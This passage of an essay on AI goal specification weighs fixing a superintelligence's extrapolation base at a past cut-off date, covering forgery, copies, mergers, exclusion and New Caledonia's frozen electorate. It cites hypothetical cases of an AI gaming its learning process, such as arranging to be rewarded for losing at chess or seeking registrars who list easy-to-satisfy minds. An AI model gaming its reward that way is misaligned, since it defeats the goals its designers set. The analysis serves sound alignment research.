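where the sum runs over every μ. The first factor says which goal is right in each possible world, and nothing the learner does can alter it. The learner's actions only affect the second factor, which is its evidence about which world it is in.

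For eligibility, R is a being's weight and μ is the state of the world before the cut-off date. Fixing eligibility at that date protects against gaming by the AI as well as by the hybrids. An AI whose task is to satisfy the eligible beings has an easier job if they want things that are easy to provide, and Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that someone could design a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars. If the AI had to accept whatever a registrar told it, it could consult the registrar most likely to list such minds, much as the child picks a parent. If eligibility is a fact about 2025, that registrar's answer is only evidence of who is eligible, and the AI gains nothing by seeking it out.

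The guarantee is weaker against the beings themselves. In the paper, the same agent acts and learns, so it can't fool itself with a forged document. Here the hybrid acts and the examiners learn, so although the hybrid can't change whether it existed in 2025, it can change what the examiners believe. Suppose half of all claimants are genuine and have certificates, and a fifth of the others forge one. Examiners who know this will consider a certificate 83 per cent likely to be genuine. If they weight each certificate holder by that probability, each forger gets 0.83 instead of 0, and each genuine claimant loses 0.17.

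Armstrong and colleagues also show that keeping the average right isn't enough. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black at chess. Before the toss, the AI can arrange to be rewarded when the other side wins. Each colour is still equally likely to be the one whose win earns the reward, but the AI can now earn it by losing on purpose, which is much easier. Similarly, a rule that fixed only the hybrids' average weight, at 0.4, would let a laboratory steer weight towards the hybrids whose wishes it shared.

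In the paper's general remedy, the AI tries to work out what it would have learned if it had followed some fixed default policy. A natural score is also counterfactual, so nobody can observe it once a being has changed itself. A cut-off date replaces the natural score with the being's actual state at an earlier time, which may have left records.

### The list, the weights and the minds

Designers can use a past date to fix who is on the list, how much each member counts, or which version of each mind the AI reads.

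| What the date fixes | What no longer pays | What still pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The list | Making new beings | Raising the score of a being on the list |
| The list and the weights | Raising a score | Killing listed people or changing what they want |
| The list, the weights and the minds | Changing a listed being in any way | Forging records of the past |

A fixed list stops a laboratory from mass-producing voters. But if the 100 hybrids are already on it and the examiners score them in the present, their scores will still rise from 0.4 to 0.7. Fixing the weights too would prevent this, but a hybrid could still edit itself to hold the same wishes more strongly, and others could try to change what listed people want.

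Fixing the minds as well closes these routes. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) is an unusually pure example. It defines an AI's goal as whatever a particular person would write down after thinking for an extremely long time in a simulated environment. The person is a mathematical model of a human brain at a particular time, so nothing that later happens to the real brain can change the goal. Christiano did not consider this an adequate solution to controlling AI, but thought it was the first precise specification of a goal that wouldn't obviously have terrible consequences.

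One objection is that the simulated person might try to predict what the AI will do with the answer, and this prediction could influence the answer, perhaps towards a goal that is easy to achieve. The reply is that the AI has no such influence over a simulated person who ignores it. But everyone in the base would have to ignore it, and among billions of people thinking about their future with a superintelligence, some would surely wonder what it was going to do.

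A more practical problem is that nobody recorded eight billion minds in 2025, so a superintelligence would have to reconstruct them from messages, photographs, other people's memories and the brains that still exist. It would probably do better with someone who had posted online for twenty years than with a farmer who had never owned a phone. People also change for good reasons. Someone who left a violent gang in 2028 might object to the AI starting from the person they were in 2025. Extrapolation might lead that earlier self out of the gang too, but it might not.

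Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest a milder safeguard for digital minds, in which an earlier saved state could observe the effects of a later change and then approve or veto it. The AI could read the present mind, including all it had learned, unless the saved state objected. This would suit an upload or a hybrid that kept backups, but Ines has no saved state.

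### What an attacker can still do

Eligibility based on a past fact is only as secure as the records of it, so the obvious attack is forgery. In 1906 an earthquake and fire destroyed San Francisco's birth records. An unjust American law at the time barred Chinese immigrants from becoming citizens, so many of them claimed the city as their birthplace. Some then sold places in their families to young men in China, who entered the country as "paper sons". Officials responded with long interrogations about villages and relatives, which some real families failed.

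Designers could make later forgery harder by publishing a fingerprint of the list, a short code computed from the whole file that would no longer match if anyone altered an entry. This works only if a list already exists. For a past date without one, designers would have to rely on hospital files, censuses and identity documents kept for other purposes. Hundreds of millions of people have no official proof of identity, so the AI would have to find them by other means.

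Killing opponents can still change the result if the AI counts only listed people who are alive when it runs. In the earlier vote, honest weights gave 480 to one side and 460 to the hybrids' side. The hybrids' allies could reverse that by killing 21 of the 480, or by changing the minds of 11 through persuasion, drugs or surgery. The designers could remove the motive for killing by keeping dead people on the list and reconstructing their minds as they were on the eligibility date, though the AI would have less evidence about the dead than about the living.

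If the designers announced the date in advance, the hybrids would all raise their scores to 0.7 before it, as they would under the ordinary rule, and then keep their gains. So the designers need to choose a date that has already passed when they announce it. Even a past date may work less well than it seems, because hybrids can expect such an announcement. Suppose each hybrid thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the designers will pick a date later than its own modification. Its motive is then 0.1 instead of 0.3, so it raises its score to 0.5, and the hybrids' share reaches 5.3 per cent. The safest date is one before anybody could alter themselves in the relevant ways. In late 2026 nobody can yet do what Ines did, so a date around now would come before nearly all of the gaming.

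The designers may also exploit the choice of date. Baum warns that designers can choose an ethically defensible rule for an indefensible reason, and many past dates are defensible. An earlier date favours countries with old populations, because a larger share of a young country's people will have been born after it. Preventing this would require making designers commit to a date before they know whom it favours, which is difficult when census figures are public.

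### Following a person through time

If the AI reads present minds, a name on a list from 2025 is useful only if the AI can tell which present mind it belongs to. That is easy for most people, but harder for minds that can rebuild themselves, because they can also split, merge or gradually replace themselves.

Suppose an upload is on the list and then makes nine copies of herself. If all ten count fully, copying becomes the new way to gain weight. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes duplicates might have to share their voting power with them. Each of the ten would have a tenth of a vote, and Dr Evil's trillion copies would have one vote between them. But under this rule, someone could steal the upload's vote by stealing her file, making 999 copies without her consent and editing them all to want something else. Those copies would hold 99.9 per cent of her vote. To prevent this,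 the AI would have to recognise which copies she had agreed to.

Merging raises the opposite problem. If two listed people join into one mind, it seems fair for that mind to hold both their votes. Suppose the list contains only the 900 baseline humans, the AI acts only where 95 per cent of the weight agrees, and a powerful machine is not on the list. The machine could pay 46 listed people to merge with it. If the merged mind kept their votes but mostly wanted what the machine wanted, the machine could block any action.

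Gradual replacement is hardest to judge. Suppose the AI checked each year that a listed person still had 95 per cent of the brain she had the year before. Someone who replaced a twentieth of her original brain every year would pass every check and have none of it left after twenty years. Comparing her brain with the original would catch this, but Ines would fail the same test. The AI could instead test for continuity of memory and character, and Ines would probably pass. It would then have to decide how much forgetting or change of character is too much, and a graded answer would be another score that people could game.

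Reading the minds as they were at the date avoids all of these problems, because the AI doesn't have to find anyone's successor. If designers can't do that, they at least need to set rules for copies and mergers before these become common.

### Who the date leaves out

The largest group that a past date excludes is people born after it. United Nations projections imply roughly 130 million births a year over the next two decades and a world population of about 9.5 billion in the mid-2040s. Of the 2.6 billion people born in those twenty years, about 2.5 billion would still be alive. If the AI ran twenty years after the date, about 26 per cent of humanity would be unlisted. After one year, about 1.5 per cent would be unlisted, and after fifty years, more than half would be. All of the unlisted people could be baseline humans, who would score 1 on any sensible measure.

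The loss would also fall unevenly, because Africa has less than a fifth of the world's people but more than a third of its births. For the first twenty years, all the unlisted humans would be under twenty, and most would have listed parents who cared about them. This would give them some protection, though parents and children often want different futures.

A date also fixes the weight of anyone who changed for medical reasons before it. If the designers take weights from a substrate measure at a date when Ines is seventy, her weight stays at 0.4 even if doctors later replace her implants with living tissue. An early date would reduce the weight of fewer such patients. People who now have cochlear implants, or electrodes to treat Parkinson's disease, still have nearly all of their brain tissue, so very few people would get a lower weight because of hardware if the date were in 2025. The designers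 could also give a weight of 1 to everyone born human before the date, including Ines, whatever has happened to their brains since.

Fixing the date may also make mistakes permanent. A test with a 1 per cent error rate would wrongly mark down 80 million baseline humans, and a fixed date would deny them a new test. The rules could still allow appeals about a person's status on that date. A woman whom the examiners wrongly recorded as a hybrid in 2025 could appeal with evidence of what she was that year. Appeals would help honest people but also give forgers another chance.

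Some injustices happened before any date that could practically be used. Baum notes that genocide left Indigenous peoples a small minority in the Americas, so any count of people living now gives their values less weight than they would otherwise have had. Baum says that an AI that ignores this in effect accepts that might makes right. Setting the date before the killings would not help much, because the AI would have to reconstruct people who died centuries ago and left few records.

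Excluding people or minds is most dangerous when they are powerful. Suppose that by 2046 hybrids run large companies and laboratories, but a list fixed in 2025 gives them no say. Since they can't get onto the list, they may try to delay the AI, sabotage it or build their own first. If eligibility had stayed open, they could have sought influence peacefully by gaming the score.

Shulman and Bostrom discuss a compromise that might reduce this danger, in which digital minds that benefit unusually from resources would get 99.99 per cent of them and humans would get 0.01 per cent. An ordinary human might find this more than 90 per cent as desirable as keeping everything, because advanced technology would make the total so large. A similar approach to votes would guarantee a share to those who were eligible at the past date and leave the rest to newcomers. Newcomers could still game their scores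 to gain weight at one another's expense, but they couldn't reduce the guaranteed share. Shulman and Bostrom say the difficulty is making any such arrangement last once one side is much stronger.

### New Caledonia's frozen electorate

New Caledonia, a French territory in the south-west Pacific, has used a past date to decide who can vote. Its Indigenous Kanak people are a minority, partly because of French settlement. In 1972 the French prime minister, Pierre Messmer, wrote that immigration would help to limit nationalist demands. The Kanak independence movement therefore had reason to fear that France could decide the question of independence by sending more voters.

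The Nouméa Accord of 1998 gave New Caledonia more self-government, promised votes on independence and restricted the electorate for its provincial assemblies, which also supply all the members of its congress. Voters had to have lived there for ten years, but the two sides disagreed about whether people who arrived after 1998 could ever qualify. France's Constitutional Council ruled in 1999 that they could, but a constitutional amendment excluded them in 2007. Broadly, people who had settled by November 1998 could vote after ten years' residence, and their children could vote as adults. Children whose parents had both arrived later could not, even if they were born in the territory. The excluded residents could still vote in municipal and French national elections.

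In 1999 the rule excluded about 7.5 per cent of people on the general electoral roll, and by 2023 about 19 per cent. In May 2024 the French National Assembly voted to admit people with ten years' residence. Riots broke out during the debate, and the unrest killed more than a dozen people and caused over €2 billion in damage. President Macron suspended the reform, and the government later dropped it. *Nouveaux rapports de force en Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026), from the Basque nationalist weekly Enbata, notes that the provincial elections due in 2024 did not take place until June 2026, the first since 2019. Enbata blames Macron for reviving the conflict.

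Politicians also signed a wider agreement at Bougival, near Paris, in July 2025. It would have created a State of New Caledonia with its own nationality, but it failed too. Wilson (2026), in *New Caledonia's Election to Set the Stage for New Talks With France*, reported shortly before the election that the latest agreement on the territory's status had been rejected and that the new representatives would determine the next round of talks.

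On 20 May 2026 the French Parliament made a smaller change, opening the provincial roll to people born in the territory but not to long-term residents born elsewhere. *Provinciales* (2026), a report in the local newspaper Les Nouvelles calédoniennes, says that 10,519 native-born people joined and that the final roll had 192,584 voters. The newcomers therefore made up about 5.5 per cent of the roll. Nouvelle-Calédonie La 1ère's *Élections provinciales 2026 en Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026) gives a slightly higher figure of 10,575 and adds that the Constitutional Council upheld the law on 28 May.

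At the end of August the UPM, a pro-independence party, declared the Bougival agreement over, though it still wanted the state, the nationality and the wider powers the agreement had offered (Les Nouvelles calédoniennes, *L'UPM acte la fin de Bougival et se tourne vers 2027*, 2026). In late November the French minister for overseas territories said she would respect the local parties' choice not to resume talks before the presidential term ends in 2027. Les Nouvelles calédoniennes' *Avenir institutionnel* (2026) quotes her as saying that this would not mean the status quo, and that changes to the organic law, which sets the territory's institutions, were possible.

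Freezing the electorate did what its supporters wanted, because nobody could change the provincial vote by moving there. But the excluded group grew every year, which made the exclusion more unfair and reopening the roll more threatening to those already on it. The unrest in 2024 began among supporters of independence who wanted to keep the restriction, so it is weak evidence that excluded people rebel and stronger evidence that people protected by a past date may fight to preserve it.

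In New Caledonia, the French Parliament, which the frozen electorate did not control, could vote to admit more people. An extrapolation base would have no equivalent, because if a superintelligence acts only on the wishes of the beings on its list, nobody outside the list can add to it.

### Starting with the living

Yudkowsky's base is simpler than a list from a past date, because it includes whoever is alive when the process starts. One of Arbital's reasons for this choice is that living people can support a plan, object to it or try to stop it, so including everyone in the current political process gives people less reason to fight over the AI. The physicist Leo Szilard, who died in 1964, can't object to being left out, but Arbital says a supermajority of extrapolated people could still choose to include him.

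Arbital also includes living people who have no power, such as very young children, members of uncontacted tribes and perhaps people in cryonic storage. They will be present in the future the AI shapes, ignoring them would be unkind, and their relatives might object. A cut-off date twenty years in the past would leave out every child, which goes against this reasoning. But counting only living people gives an attacker a reason to kill, and a list that kept people after they died would not.

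One reader of Arbital's article doubts that the living are an obvious choice, since others might propose everyone who has ever lived, every creature whose wishes an AI could extrapolate, or people in proportion to their present influence. The reader adds that if the aim is to avoid conflict, the natural solution is to give each party enough influence that it has no reason to defect. Equal votes would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved. Avoiding conflict is also a reason to give powerful hybrids some weight, whether or not they deserve it.

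Yudkowsky's main answer to worries about exclusion is that the people in the first round can admit others in the next. Starting with a narrow base also makes mistakes easier to correct, because beings that already have votes can use them to stay in. Arbital warns that including all mammals from the start could make an error permanent, since extrapolated animals might have very strange preferences and could outvote humans. If leaving them out turned out to be a mistake, humans who had thought about it for longer could let them in.

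But a past cutoff date makes newcomers depend on insiders. Suppose the eligibility list contains only the 900 baseline humans, who oppose admitting the hybrids by 480 to 420. At least 31 opponents would have to change their minds for the hybrids to win a majority, and 120 if admission required 60 per cent. The hybrids can argue, make friends and offer deals, but they can't vote. They may reasonably doubt that extrapolation will make the insiders generous, because admitting the hybrids would reduce the insiders' own power.

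The moral objection to a cut-off date is that it treats identical minds differently. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence. A cut-off date could give a full vote to a hybrid from 2025 and nothing to its exact duplicate from 2026. Bostrom and Shulman do allow exceptions for practical reasons. For example, a society might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to discourage people from making them. They also argue that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a society must either modify "one person, one vote" or regulate the making of such minds.

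This defence works well for a laboratory's hundredth copy of the same loyal mind, but not for a child born in 2027, whose parents weren't trying to win a vote. Bostrom and Shulman also advise against making many permanent choices early, particularly ones that might remove the will to reverse them. A fixed date with no way to admit anyone later would be such a choice.

### Dates that move

A rolling date lets newcomers in automatically. If each round of the process uses facts from ten years earlier, the first round excludes children under ten, about 13 per cent of humanity in the mid-2040s, who can join later. But a rolling date also gives a patient hybrid advance notice of a future cutoff, so it can change itself now and wait. If it thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that the AI will run late enough for the change to count, its motive falls from 0.3 to 0.06, and it stops at a score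 of 0.46. Most of the motive returns once it knows that there will be another round in ten years.

A waiting period is stricter, because a change has to last the whole period before it counts. Renting nine boxes of neurons would cost the small hybrid $2,700 for a week but about $1.4 million for ten years. A hybrid that edits its preferences once pays nothing extra, though it has to live with them for a decade. A waiting period also hurts patients. If every operation restarts the period, Ines might put off a repair she needs because the AI is about to run.

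With inheritance, the date stays fixed but people on the list can pass on their weight. New Caledonia gave a full vote to each child of an eligible parent, which is fair to children but rewards groups for having more of them. Letting people pass on only a fixed total, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest for copies, removes that reward but concentrates votes in families that have few children. Two parents with one vote each would leave two votes to an only child, or half a vote to each of four children. If the children marry into similar families and have as many children as their parents did, the only grandchild in the small family gets four votes and each grandchild in the large family gets a quarter of a vote.

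| Rule | Who is left out after 20 years | What gaming still pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed past date | Everyone born since, about 26% of humanity | None that begins after the date |
| Ten-year rolling date | Children under ten, about 13% | Changes made ten years ahead |
| Ten-year waiting period | Children under ten, and beings that have recently changed | Changes that last ten years |
| Fixed date with inheritance | Beings without a listed parent | False claims to be an heir |

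If the first round happens soon, a fixed date excludes few people and is the hardest of the four options to game. Inheritance would protect children if the first round came later, but the designers would have to define a child. A laboratory could grow a hybrid's neurons from a listed woman's cells, raise the hybrid in her house and say that it was her daughter. If the woman agreed, the examiners would need a reason to refuse, and refusing because the hybrid wasn't human enough would bring back the humanness score.
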